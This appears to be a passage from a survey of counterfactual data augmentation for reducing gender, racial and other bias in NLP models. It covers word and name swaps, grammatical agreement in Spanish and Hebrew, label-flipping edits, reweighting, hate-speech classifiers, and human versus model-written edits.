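Hall Maudslay and colleagues also tested their own method and embedding debiasing when they compared swaps on news text and Wikipedia. They ran embedding debiasing with and without the paired names to check whether a longer list was all that mattered. The table shows WEAT scores, where zero means no bias.

| Treatment | News: art and mathematics | News: arts and sciences | Wikipedia: art and mathematics | Wikipedia: arts and sciences |
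|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.51 |
| Grammatical swap, substitution | 0.96 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.53 |
| Name swap, augmentation | −0.49 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 1.54 |
| Name swap, substitution | −0.19 | 0.48 | 1.05 | 1.37 |
| Embedding debiasing | −0.73 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 1.24 |
| Embedding debiasing with names | 0.30 | 0.54 | −0.46 | −0.42 |

On news text, swapping names left no statistically detectable bias on these two tests. On Wikipedia, most of the bias remained, and only embedding debiasing with names did well. Adding names mattered much more than the choice between substitution and augmentation.

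Another test measures whether male first names such as "John" are closer to career words, and female ones such as "Amy" to family words. On news text, the name swap with substitution lowered the score only from 1.74 to 1.45, though one would expect it to do especially well on a test that uses names. Again, this may be partly because WEAT scores are relative.

These tests measure direct bias, the association of a word with explicitly gendered words. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, had shown that removing direct bias can leave a lot of indirect bias behind. After embedding debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". They used a program to sort the 1,000 words that had been most strongly gendered into two clusters by their embeddings alone. The clusters matched the words' original gender in 99.9%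 of cases before debiasing and 92.5% afterwards. A program that screens job applications could use such indirect bias to favour men even if the applications contained no pronouns.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues repeated the clustering test and scored it with the V-measure, which is 1 if the clusters match the genders perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Swapping names with substitution reduced the score by 58% on news text, to 0.420, and by 39% on Wikipedia, to 0.609. Embedding debiasing with the same names reduced it by only 11% and 1%, so the longer list can't fully explain the reduction. Both forms of the name swap did significantly better than every other treatment. The swaps without names failed to remove this kind of bias, so the improvement came from swapping names rather than from substitution.

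The percentages make the improvement sound larger than it is. If a is the share of words in the cluster of their original gender, and the errors fall equally on both genders, then

V = 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a).

By this formula, a score of 0.420 means that about 86% of the words are still grouped with others of their original gender, and 0.609 means about 92%. In a second test, the researchers trained a classifier on 1,000 formerly gendered words and had it predict the gender of 4,000 others. With the name swap and substitution, the best treatment on this test, the classifier was still right for 88.9% of the words on Wikipedia, where random guessing would give 50%. Some of these associations are harmless, however. As the researchers point out, engineers and cars may go together for reasons that have little to do with gender.

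The swaps did almost no damage to the embeddings. The embeddings' correlation with SimLex-999, a set of human judgements of how similar words are, fell from 0.385 to 0.380 on news text and from 0.368 to 0.362 on Wikipedia. Results for classifying film reviews as positive or negative also changed little. Swapping and embedding debiasing differed most clearly on analogies that should depend on gender, such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". On news text, untreated embeddings had an error rate of 9.3% on these analogies. The best version of embedding debiasing raised it to 27.1%, while the swaps lowered it. Embedding debiasing had thus removed some necessary information about gender that swapping preserved.

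Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020), in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, later applied the name swap to GAP, a collection of 4,454 Wikipedia passages, and trained BERT further on the result. They measured how much mentioning each job changed the log probability of words such as "mother" or "father". The difference between male and female words shrank from 0.99 to 0.08 for male-dominated jobs and from 1.18 to 0.50 for female-dominated jobs. However, they did not train a comparison model on the unaltered passages, and GAP already mentions men and women equally often, so some of the improvement may come from the original passages rather than the swap.

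### Why one Spanish noun changes the whole sentence

In Spanish, "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" (the German engineer is very skilled) becomes "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta" when the engineer is a woman. The article and both adjectives change with the noun, while "es" (is) and "muy" (very) stay the same. Swapping words using a list that contains only the pair "ingeniero" and "ingeniera" would produce "El ingeniera alemán es muy experto", which is wrong in three places. The rules also differ between languages. For example, verbs show gender in Hebrew but not in Spanish.

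Adding every adjective would make the list enormous, and a program would still have to decide which adjectives describe the person. For example, annotators for *The Arabic Parallel Gender Corpus 2.0* (2021) introduced 27,596 new gendered words when they rewrote Arabic sentences for the other gender. Of these, 96.9% were other forms of the same word, and only 3.1% were different words, as with "king" and "queen".

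No such collection of paired sentences existed for Spanish or Hebrew when Zmigrod and colleagues began. They used treebanks instead, which are collections of ordinary sentences with grammatical annotations. Their system works in four steps:

1. A parser finds the grammatical links between words, such as which noun an adjective describes. Other programs find each word's dictionary form and its tags, for example "masculine singular".
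2. The system changes the gender tag of a noun that refers to a person, here "ingeniero".
3. A statistical model infers which other tags have to change.
4. A neural network produces the new words from the dictionary forms and the new tags, so that "experto" with a feminine tag becomes "experta".

The third step uses a Markov random field, a model that scores each combination of tags by multiplying scores for its parts. If T is the tree of grammatical links, mᵢ the tag of word i and pᵢ its part of speech, then

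Pr(m | T, p) ∝ ∏ φᵢ(mᵢ) · ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ | pᵢ, pⱼ, ℓ),

where the product runs over all links in the tree, each connecting a word i to a word j by a relation of type ℓ. The factor ψ is high if the two tags go well together in that relation, and the system learns its values from the treebank. The factor φ discourages unnecessary changes. It equals a number α greater than 1 if a word keeps its original tag, and 1 if the tag changes.

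For example, once "ingeniera" is feminine, the article can stay masculine, which scores α · ψ(masculine, feminine), or become feminine, which scores ψ(feminine, feminine). It changes if ψ, which is estimated from the treebank, is more than α times as high for the matching pair as for the mismatched pair. Zmigrod and colleagues set the logarithm of α to 1, so α is about 2.7 if the logarithm is natural. Spanish articles almost always agree with their nouns, so their ratio easily exceeds this threshold.

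The same test explains the system's main weakness. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and a writer), both nouns refer to one person, so both should change. But two nouns joined by "and" often refer to different people, and the treebank gives little reason to expect their genders to match, so the system may leave "escritor" masculine. Information about which nouns refer to the same person would help, but it would add loops to the tree, and the algorithm that finds the best combination of tags is exact only without loops.

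The model in the third step takes tags and grammatical links as input, but not the words, so it can't turn a female nurse into a male doctor, as a less constrained generator might.

### Accuracy and the fall in stereotyping

Native speakers rewrote 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences to provide correct answers. Zmigrod and colleagues compared their learned values of ψ with values set by hand from well-known grammar rules, such as agreement between nouns and adjectives. In the table, precision is the share of the system's tag changes that were correct, and recall is the share of the necessary changes that it made. The table shows the simpler of two learned versions. The other, a neural version, did no better overall.

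| Language and method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct word forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, hand-written rules | 97.0% | 51.5% | 67.2% | 86.3% |
| Spanish, learned | 92.7% | 74.0% | 82.3% | 89.5% |
| Hebrew, hand-written rules | 89.0% | 40.1% | 55.3% | 83.6% |
| Hebrew, learned | 87.1% | 62.4% | 72.7% | 86.8% |

The hand-written rules were slightly more precise than the learned version, but they missed about half of the necessary changes in Spanish and more in Hebrew. Learning raised recall by 22 percentage points in both languages. Tag accuracy, in the last column, makes the results look better than they are. Together with precision and recall, it implies that only about a fifth of the words counted had to change, so a system that changed nothing would get about 80% of the tags right. Even the learned version missed a quarter of the changes in Spanish and more than a third in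 Hebrew, so many of its copies must contain agreement errors.

To test the effect on stereotypes, they trained language models on Wikipedia text in Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian. They compared the probability of masculine phrases such as "el ingeniero bueno" (the good engineer) with that of their feminine counterparts, using nouns for people and the adjectives for good, bad, smart and beautiful. Their measure was the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, which is zero when the two are equally likely. The system shrank this number by an average factor of 2.5, with the factor ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish.

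For the phrase "the good engineer" in Spanish, the logarithm of the masculine-to-feminine likelihood ratio fell from 3.7 to 2.0. If this is a natural logarithm, the masculine phrase went from about 40 times as likely as the feminine one to about 7 times, which is still a clear preference. The measure doesn't separate a stereotype about engineers from a general preference for masculine forms. However, when Spanish nouns that were mostly masculine in the text were measured separately from those that were mostly feminine, the bias fell for both groups.

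The naive swap also reduced stereotyping in some of the languages, but it made the models' grammar worse. After training on the naively swapped copies, the Spanish model assigned the ungrammatical "el ingeniera bueno" about twice the probability of the correct "el ingeniero bueno". With the full system, the correct phrase was about 150 times as likely as the ungrammatical one, compared with about 100 times in the untreated model. Hebrew was the only language where the full system had no such advantage, which fits its lower accuracy there.

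This system combines hand-written rules with learned components. People chose the four steps and the list of nouns, but the parser, the agreement model and the network that forms the words were all trained on data. The English name swap also relies on a trained program to recognise names. Rules and learned generators are therefore two ends of a range. *GeNRe* (2025) covers much of that range by making French text gender-neutral in three ways: with hand-written rules, with a fine-tuned model and with a model that follows instructions.

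### Bias scores from ungrammatical copies

Some later work has gone back to swapping words without repairing agreement. Galea and Borg (2025), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, translated an English list into 193 Maltese pairs and trained two Maltese versions of BERT on the original and swapped text. They found grammatical errors in 25.5% of the 200 swapped copies they checked. Yet the CrowS-Pairs score of the model trained only on Maltese fell from 55.4 to 49.2, where 50 means no preference, and its SEAT score fell from 0.53 to 0.46.

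This is weak evidence that agreement hardly matters for reducing bias. Only about a sixth of the pairs in the original English benchmark concern gender, so a gender swap alone is unlikely to have changed the total score by six points. The additional training probably contributed. Galea and Borg also didn't test how well the models handled other tasks afterwards.

Results in other languages are inconsistent. *Multiple-Debias* (Liang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used machine-translated word lists to train two multilingual models and measured how far the models' CrowS-Pairs gender scores were from 50. In Spanish, the distance grew from 4.3 to 22.8 points for mBERT and shrank from 8.6 to 0.3 for XLM-R. Each result comes from a single training run on a machine-translated benchmark, so it is hard to say how much of these changes is due to chance.

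Grammatical gender also interferes with the measurements. When Bartl and colleagues applied their test to German, female words had an average association of about 2.1 and male words about 1.4, whether men or women dominated the job. The job title's ending revealed the person's gender, which hid any stereotype. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) avoids this in Spanish by leaving both the person and the job blank and offering complete pairs, "él" with "ingeniero" and "ella" with "ingeniera", so both answers are grammatical.

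### What both repairs miss

Neither system handles everything that conveys gender. Words such as "breastfeed" have no male partner, and some pairs may do harm. Hall Maudslay and colleagues warned that pairing "manager" with "manageress" preserves the idea that a manager is a man, but *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) still uses a list that includes this pair. The two systems also don't make up for each other's omissions. The Spanish and Hebrew system doesn't change names, so a sentence about María the engineer would keep her name while the rest became masculine.

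The list of names is American. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) points out that Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany. If the list treats "Andrea" as female, the swap would give an Italian man called Andrea another man's name and the pronoun "she". The paper also cites error rates between 4.6% and 86% for tools that infer people's gender or race from names. Such errors are more serious when labelling real people than when balancing a text, where what counts is how a name is usually perceived. But the swap will still work worst for people whose names are rare in American records.

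Both systems recognise only two genders. Extending the list is not enough to add the singular "they", because English verbs have to agree with it. In *They, Them, Theirs* (2021), for example, "when he grows up" becomes "when they grow up", and "fireman" becomes "firefighter". *Tokenization Matters* (Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2023) found that newer pronouns such as "xe" are harder for language models to learn because the models split rare words into fragments. After further training on text containing these pronouns, accuracy was 14.1% when the model split them and up to 58.4% when it kept them whole. Adding altered copies may therefore achieve little for these pronouns unless the model's vocabulary changes too.

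Race doesn't fit into pairs either, since there are more than two groups and few words that name them. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) swaps only "black" and "white", with exceptions for phrases such as "Black Friday". *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* uses lists of countries, first names and surnames for four American groups, and picks each replacement at random from the other groups. Liang and colleagues found that swapping racial terms made the average score worse for both models, from 7.0 to 9.0 points away from 50 for mBERT and from 7.8 to 10.8 for XLM-R.

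Hall Maudslay and colleagues had suggested using names to reduce racial bias, and An and Rudinger tried something close to this. They replaced the names in a set of questions about everyday social situations so that racial groups and genders appeared equally often, which made the training set 16 times as large. After they trained BERT on it, the pattern of the model's mistakes still revealed which group a name belonged to, almost as clearly as before. They concluded that much of the bias came from pretraining, and left open whether balancing the pretraining text would work better.

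Neither 2019 system handles age, and swapping word pairs probably could not handle it. To turn a 25-year-old nurse into a 70-year-old one, an editor has to change the number and everything that depends on it, such as the year she qualified or a remark about her grandparents.

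## Edited reviews and hate-speech posts: augmentation against spurious cues

The swaps described so far keep a text's label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton instead collected edits that flip the label, for film reviews and for a reasoning task (*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, 2019). Other researchers then applied the idea to sexist and hateful posts, with mixed effects on the groups that classifiers of such posts should protect.

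### Film reviews rewritten by hand

Kaushik and colleagues took 2,500 reviews from the film site IMDb, half of them positive. They paid crowdworkers $0.65 per review to reverse the sentiment while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Each edit took about five minutes. The researchers checked every edit by hand, rejected about 2%, and kept 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

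One reviewer complained of "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave the film 3 stars out of 10. An editor made the review positive by changing "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8. Unchanged words such as "sports" now appear in both the negative and the positive version, so they no longer help to predict the label, whereas "worst", "wildest" and the two ratings do.

The same happened with words for film genres. Linear classifiers trained on only the originals or only the edited reviews gave large weights to words such as "horror" and "romantic". In classifiers trained on both, these words no longer predicted the verdict. The table shows the accuracy of a linear classifier and of BERT on original and edited test reviews.

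| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

The linear classifier trained on originals did no better than guessing on the edited reviews, and even training it on 19,000 originals helped only a little. BERT trained on originals was much more accurate on the edited reviews, probably because it had been pretrained on more varied text. With the training set held at 3,400 reviews, including the edits raised BERT's accuracy on edited reviews by 9 points and lowered its accuracy on originals by 1.7 points.

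These edited test reviews favour the method because they came from the same pool of editors as the training copies. Text from other sources is a fairer test. Training BERT on the mixed set instead of 3,400 originals raised its accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

The second task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The people who wrote the hypotheses in SNLI, the usual dataset, had such regular habits that a classifier can label 69% of the pairs correctly without seeing the premise. Kaushik and colleagues had workers rewrite the premise while keeping the hypothesis, so that the same hypothesis occurred with all three labels, and then rewrite the hypothesis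 while keeping the premise. This gave 6,664 edited training pairs.

The accuracy of a classifier that saw only the hypotheses fell to 44% when it was trained on the originals and edits together, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. BERT correctly classified 64.6% of the pairs with edited premises after training on 8,300 pairs that included the edits, compared with 44.6% after training on 8,300 originals. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs was lower with the edits, at 73.5% instead of 77.8%, partly because it gave up a cue that works within the dataset.

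### Why changing the cause weakens the cue

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) uses a linear model to show when such edits work. In a minimal version, the label y is +1 or −1, and each text has two features. The feature r represents what should decide the label, such as the reviewer's opinion, and s represents a spurious cue, such as the genre. In the original data, each feature equals y plus independent noise with variance 1. The features therefore predict the label equally well, and there is no basis in the data for preferring r to s.

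Fitting y by w_r·r + w_s·s with least squares leads to two equations:

2w_r + w_s = 1 and w_r + 2w_s = 1.

The coefficient 2 is the average of r² and of s², the coefficient 1 is the average of r times s, and the 1 on the right is the average of r times y and of s times y. The solution is w_r = w_s = ⅓, so the model relies on the genre as much as on the opinion.

An edited copy has the label −y. The edit moves r to the other side, so r still agrees with the label, but s stays where it was and now disagrees. Across originals and copies together, s times the label averages zero, and so does r times s. The equations become

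2w_r = 1 and 2w_s = 0.

The opinion now has a weight of ½ and the genre has a weight of 0. The editor only had to leave the genre unchanged and didn't need to know it was a cue.

### Edits that change only some of the causes

For the same reason, augmentation can make the model ignore a feature it should use. If two features should both affect the label and the editor changes only one, the other stays the same while the label flips, as the genre did, so the model learns to ignore it too.

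In an example from Joshi and He, the premise describes a lady whose two children are eating pizza. An editor turns the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". A model trained on such pairs may rely only on the verb and miss the contradiction created by changing "two" to "three" instead.

How much harm this does depends on how much of the signal the edits reach. Let a be the edited feature's share of the total signal from the features that should matter, and let the spurious cue be as strong as all of these together. One can measure a model's error as its average squared distance from an ideal model that uses every proper feature and ignores the cue, on test data where the cue is useless. Without augmentation, the error is 1/6. With incomplete edits, it is

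½ − a/(1 + a),

which is zero if the edits cover everything (a = 1) but 0.3 if they cover a quarter of the signal, almost twice the error of doing nothing. The break-even point is a = ½. Joshi and He put it higher, at about 0.77, but the assumptions they state lead to one half. By either figure, careful edits of too few things can leave a model worse off than no edits.

Real edits do seem to be incomplete. When two workers edited the same film review for Kaushik and colleagues, the places they changed overlapped by only about 26% on average. There are apparently many ways to reverse a review's verdict, and each editor uses only some of them.

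To test the prediction, Joshi and He sorted the edited SNLI pairs by the kind of change and trained RoBERTa, a stronger variant of BERT, on one kind at a time. Each of these training sets had 700 original pairs and their 700 edited versions, and the baseline had 1,400 unedited pairs. The columns show accuracy on different kinds of edit.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed |
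|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Word replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions improved performance on insertions but lowered it by 14 points on negations. Training on phrase replacements hurt performance least, probably because that category includes many kinds of change.

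The results were better for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, where only 683 of 9,427 training examples were edits. Training on edits that replaced words raised accuracy on all five kinds of edit that Joshi and He tested, for example from 61.0% to 70.8% on changed numbers. Edits seem less likely to keep a model from learning other features when most of the training data is unedited.

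Joshi and He also tested the SNLI models on MNLI, an inference dataset with more varied sources. Accuracy rose as they included more kinds of edit in a training set of fixed size. But edited data beat unedited data only up to about 2,000 examples, and the advantage also depended on the model. BERT scored 60.2% with edits and 59.7% without, a negligible difference, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, likewise found that adding edited pairs was no better than adding a similar number of ordinary ones. There is therefore little reason to pay for edits if a new pair costs about as much.

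The edits even strengthened one spurious cue. Editors often produced a contradiction by inserting a word such as "not", which made negation a better predictor of contradiction. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. The theory assumes that editors change only what should determine the label, but their editing habits can introduce other patterns that a model learns.

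### Re-weighting instead of rewriting

A dataset owner who knows the spurious cue can also leave the texts unchanged and give rare combinations of cue and label more weight in training. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) compare this reweighting with label-preserving edits in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*. Their main example is a classifier that diagnoses patients from hospital notes. If one doctor sees most of the patients with a certain illness, the classifier may learn to recognise the doctor's writing style instead of the illness.

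Suppose that there are 1,000 notes, half of them about pneumonia. Doctor A wrote 450 of the pneumonia notes and 50 of the others, and doctor B wrote the rest. Re-weighting multiplies the loss on each note by

P(illness) × P(doctor) / P(illness and doctor).

The weight is 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56, for the 900 typical notes and 0.25/0.05 = 5 for the 100 unusual ones. Style and illness are then unrelated in the weighted data, but a tenth of the notes carry half of the weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the 1,000 notes are equivalent to about 360 equally weighted ones. If doctor A had written all the pneumonia notes, no weighting could separate style from illness.

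Augmentation would instead rewrite every note in the other doctor's style, giving 500 notes for each combination of doctor and illness. In the error bound that Feder and colleagues derive, the error from a limited sample no longer grows with the strength of the spurious correlation. But the bound has an extra term for the distance between the generated notes and those the doctors would have written. More data reduces the error from re-weighting, but it doesn't reduce the error that a bad rewriter adds through this term.

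They tested this on restaurant reviews, selected so that mentioning the food correlated with the overall rating (0.72). They paired each review with others that had similar ratings but differed in whether they mentioned food, then prompted a language model to rewrite the review to match the others in that respect. On reviews where the correlation did not hold, accuracy was 64% without treatment, 68% with re-weighting and 75% with the rewrites. Adding reviews that the model generated without matched examples lowered accuracy to 62%.

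The main experiment on the hospital notes used embeddings as the copies instead of texts. The method estimated how a note's embedding would have changed under another caregiver, using data from similar patients whom that caregiver had treated. On notes from other hospitals, this raised precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8, and it did better than re-weighting. In a simulation with deliberately worsened copies, re-weighting became the better choice only when the damage was severe.

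### False alarms on posts that mention a group

Harmful language is a harder case because words that name a group are part of many attacks but can also be a spurious cue. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on data in which some of the original posts, up to half for hate speech, were replaced with edited ones. People had edited posts to remove sexism, or to make hateful posts harmless and harmless ones hateful. The researchers tested the classifiers on real posts containing gendered or other identity words, and on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases that includes many harmless mentions of groups. For sexism, they used only the HateCheck cases about women.

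| Test | BERT's training data | Macro F1 | Harmless posts flagged | Harmful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, real posts | originals | 0.57 | 16% | 64% |
| | with edits | 0.65 | 37% | 33% |
| Hate speech, real posts | originals | 0.60 | 36% | 44% |
| | with edits | 0.65 | 43% | 24% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | originals | 0.49 | 32% | 57% |
| | with edits | 0.53 | 49% | 41% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | originals | 0.67 | 24% | 35% |
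| | with edits | 0.88 | 8% | 13% |

Macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless posts, improved on every test. But in three of the four cases, the classifier also flagged more harmless posts. On the 2,224 real posts in the sexism test, it missed about 365 fewer sexist posts and wrongly flagged about 220 more harmless ones. Wrongly flagging posts may hurt women who describe their own experience of sexism.

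Joshi and He's model suggests why. An editor can make "Women can't drive" harmless by writing "Some people can't drive". Only the word "women" has been replaced, so training on the pair pushes the classifier to treat that word as the cause of the label. Sen and colleagues separated edits that change identity words from other edits, such as inserting a negation. On hate speech, the classifiers trained only on identity-word edits had the highest false positive rates. Training on both kinds of edit reduced false positives without lowering F1. Some of the increase in false positives may also come from the classifiers flagging more posts of every kind, since they also missed fewer harmful posts.

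The exception in the last row fits this explanation. Most of the hate-speech edits (55%) changed words that express emotion, and the classifier trained on them correctly accepted sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims", which the other classifier flagged.

### When swapping the group changes the label

Label-preserving swaps could also be added so that each group appears equally often in toxic and harmless posts, but Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) explain in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* why this is risky. Their baseline classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%, though the two sentences should get the same score. But "That's so gay" is a common insult, unlike "That's so straight", so a swapped copy that keeps the label "toxic" is a wrongly labelled training example. Forcing the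 scores to match could even make the classifier miss attacks on the more vulnerable group.

Garg and colleagues studied three treatments, using 160,000 comments from Wikipedia and a list of 50 identity terms. The first replaces every listed term with the same placeholder, which they call blindness. The second is ordinary augmentation with swapped copies. The third, counterfactual logit pairing, adds a penalty to the training loss:

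total loss = Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|.

Here J is the ordinary loss, x′ is a randomly swapped version of the comment x, and g is the classifier's score before it becomes a probability. λ sets how strongly training pushes the two scores together. The penalty doesn't assign x′ a label, but using it still assumes that both versions should get the same score. Garg and colleagues report that blindness and logit pairing reduce the differences between groups without harming accuracy, but they don't claim this for augmentation.

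To limit false pairs, they also tried applying the penalty only to comments that people had rated harmless. Most swaps leave a harmless comment harmless, but when a comment is toxic because it uses a stereotype about one group, most swaps remove what made it toxic.

*Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2021) introduced a finer filter. The method swaps each group term for others from a list of 77 and keeps a swap only if the language model GPT-2 rates the new sentence at least as likely as the original. It uses GPT-2's bias to find sentences in which groups are not interchangeable. For example, GPT-2 has learned the stereotype linking Muslims to terrorism, so it rates a sentence making that link as less likely with most other groups, and the filter discards those swaps.

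BERT was trained with the pairing penalty on posts from the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. The score gap in the table is the sum of the differences in the model's scores between versions of simple template sentences that name different groups. A smaller gap is fairer.

| Swaps that the penalty uses | Gab, F1 | Gab, score gap | Stormfront, F1 | Stormfront, score gap |
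|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 73.3 | 1.99 | 78.5 | 1.16 |
| All swaps of harmless posts | 70.0 | 1.98 | 77.6 | 0.98 |
| Swaps that pass the filter | 73.3 | 0.87 | 82.0 | 0.53 |

Filtering roughly halved the gap on both datasets without lowering F1. But the filter does not measure meaning reliably. When three of the researchers chose which of two swaps better preserved a sentence's meaning, they agreed with the model in 63% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

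### Label-flipping edits written by models

Researchers have also tried to automate label-flipping edits. An early general-purpose generator is Polyjuice, which Wu and colleagues published in 2021. It is GPT-2 fine-tuned on existing counterfactual datasets, according to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021). The user supplies a sentence and a code for the kind of change, such as negation, deletion or a changed quantity. The user can also put blanks where the change should go, as *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) describes. Polyjuice then generates a variant without targeting a particular label. Its developers estimate that the label stays the same in 40 to 63% of cases, depending on the task.

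Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, compared Polyjuice with human editors and with two models that follow instructions, ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) and the smaller, openly available Flan-T5. They told ChatGPT and Flan-T5 to reverse the label and assumed every edit had done so. Two of the researchers then checked 100 edits from each generator for each task without seeing the originals. ChatGPT failed to reverse the label in 14% of the sexism edits and 42% of the hate-speech edits. For Polyjuice and Flan-T5 together, the failure rates work out at about 79% for sexism and 84% for hate speech.

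The failures often came from changing too little. Flan-T5 changed "more" to "less" in "Men are more willing to take risks than women", but the result is just as much a generalisation about the sexes. In hate speech, Polyjuice and Flan-T5 changed about two or three words on average, human editors about seven and ChatGPT more than fourteen. ChatGPT's longer rewrites flipped the label more often, but they also changed more of the text that should have stayed the same, and according to the theory above, unchanged context weakens a spurious cue.

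When RoBERTa was trained on the edits and tested on posts from other sources, human edits worked best for hate speech, and a mixture of human and generated edits worked best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits came fairly close to the human ones. This is surprising because edits made up half of the hate-speech training data, so with ChatGPT's edits roughly a fifth of all the labels must have been wrong. Edits from Polyjuice and Flan-T5 did poorly. ChatGPT also tended to delete identity words, so its edits may cause the same false alarms as the human edits did.

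One solution is to check only some of the labels by hand. In *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023) generated edits with Polyjuice, had people label 10% of them, and used the labelled edits to train a second classifier. This classifier takes the original text, its label and the edit, and predicts the edit's label. It can learn, for instance, that adding "supposed to be" before "great" usually turns praise into criticism. They also chose the edits about which the classifier was most uncertain, since those were the most informative. The resulting data reduced errors on datasets from other sources by 14 to 21%, about as much as fully hand-labelled data.

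Newer models write much better edits. *Dually Self-Improved Counterfactual Data Augmentation Using Large Language Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, to edit inference pairs. The system first trains RoBERTa on the original data and picks the three phrases in each premise that receive the most attention, a measure of how strongly the network draws on them. Qwen rewrites one phrase at a time to produce a chosen label. RoBERTa scores each rewrite by the increase in that label's probability, and Qwen trains further on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring rewrites. Finally, RoBERTa trains again on the originals and the best edits, with less weight on the edits.

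They compared the result with Kaushik and colleagues' human edits, with *AutoCAD* (2022), an automatic system built on the older model T5, and with Qwen prompted without the extra training. The table gives F1 scores on an ambiguous part of SNLI and on the half of MNLI's test data that comes from sources not used in its training data.

| Edits added to the training data | SNLI, ambiguous part | MNLI, other sources |
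|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 87.0 |
| Human | 61.3 | 87.1 |
| *AutoCAD* | 57.5 | 87.4 |
| Qwen (14 billion parameters), prompted only | 62.8 | 88.7 |
| Qwen (14 billion parameters), full system | 64.9 | 89.3 |

Edits from the larger Qwen model beat the human ones even without extra training, the reverse of the ranking Sen and colleagues found in 2023. This doesn't show that each edit is better than a human one, because there are only a few thousand human edits, all based on SNLI, while the automatic systems could edit all 20,000 training pairs in the SNLI experiment and 50,000 pairs from MNLI itself. Still, the main practical reason for using a model is that it can produce so many edits.

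The system also uses RoBERTa to select what to change and to check whether the label has flipped. If RoBERTa relies on a spurious cue, its attention may be concentrated on that cue, and an edit that changes the cue but not the meaning may pass the check. Such an edit would reinforce the mistake. Higher F1 on standard test sets can't rule this out, because a cue that predicts the label in the training data often predicts it in those test sets too.

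## A generator trained on human rewrites: the perturber and FairBERTa

Polyjuice and the prompted models were used to write edits that flip a label. Edits that preserve the label, such as changing the woman in a text to a man, also need a generator that takes the whole passage into account. But training a generator requires parallel data, and for years nobody had enough of it. In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) hired crowdworkers to produce 98,583 rewrites that change a person's gender, race or age. They trained a generator, the perturber, on this dataset, which they call PANDA, and then pretrained a language model, FairBERTa, on text that the perturber had rewritten.

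### How crowdworkers built PANDA

The original texts came from novels, Wikipedia articles, film reviews and datasets for question answering and natural language inference. Many passages mention no people, so a program first ranked them by

score = (m₀ × named entities + m₁ × listed words) / length of the passage.

The listed words are 785 terms that indicate gender, race or age, including first names. Another program finds the named entities, and the weights m₀ and m₁ are adjustable.

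Over five months, 524 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, annotated and rewrote the selected passages in three stages. One worker marked the words that reveal a person's gender, race or age. Another chose the group that each word indicates. A third received the passage with one marked word and a target group, and rewrote it so that every reference to that person matched the target group, with as few other changes as possible. Workers changed one person and one attribute at a time, so "her mother" could become "his mother" but not "his father".

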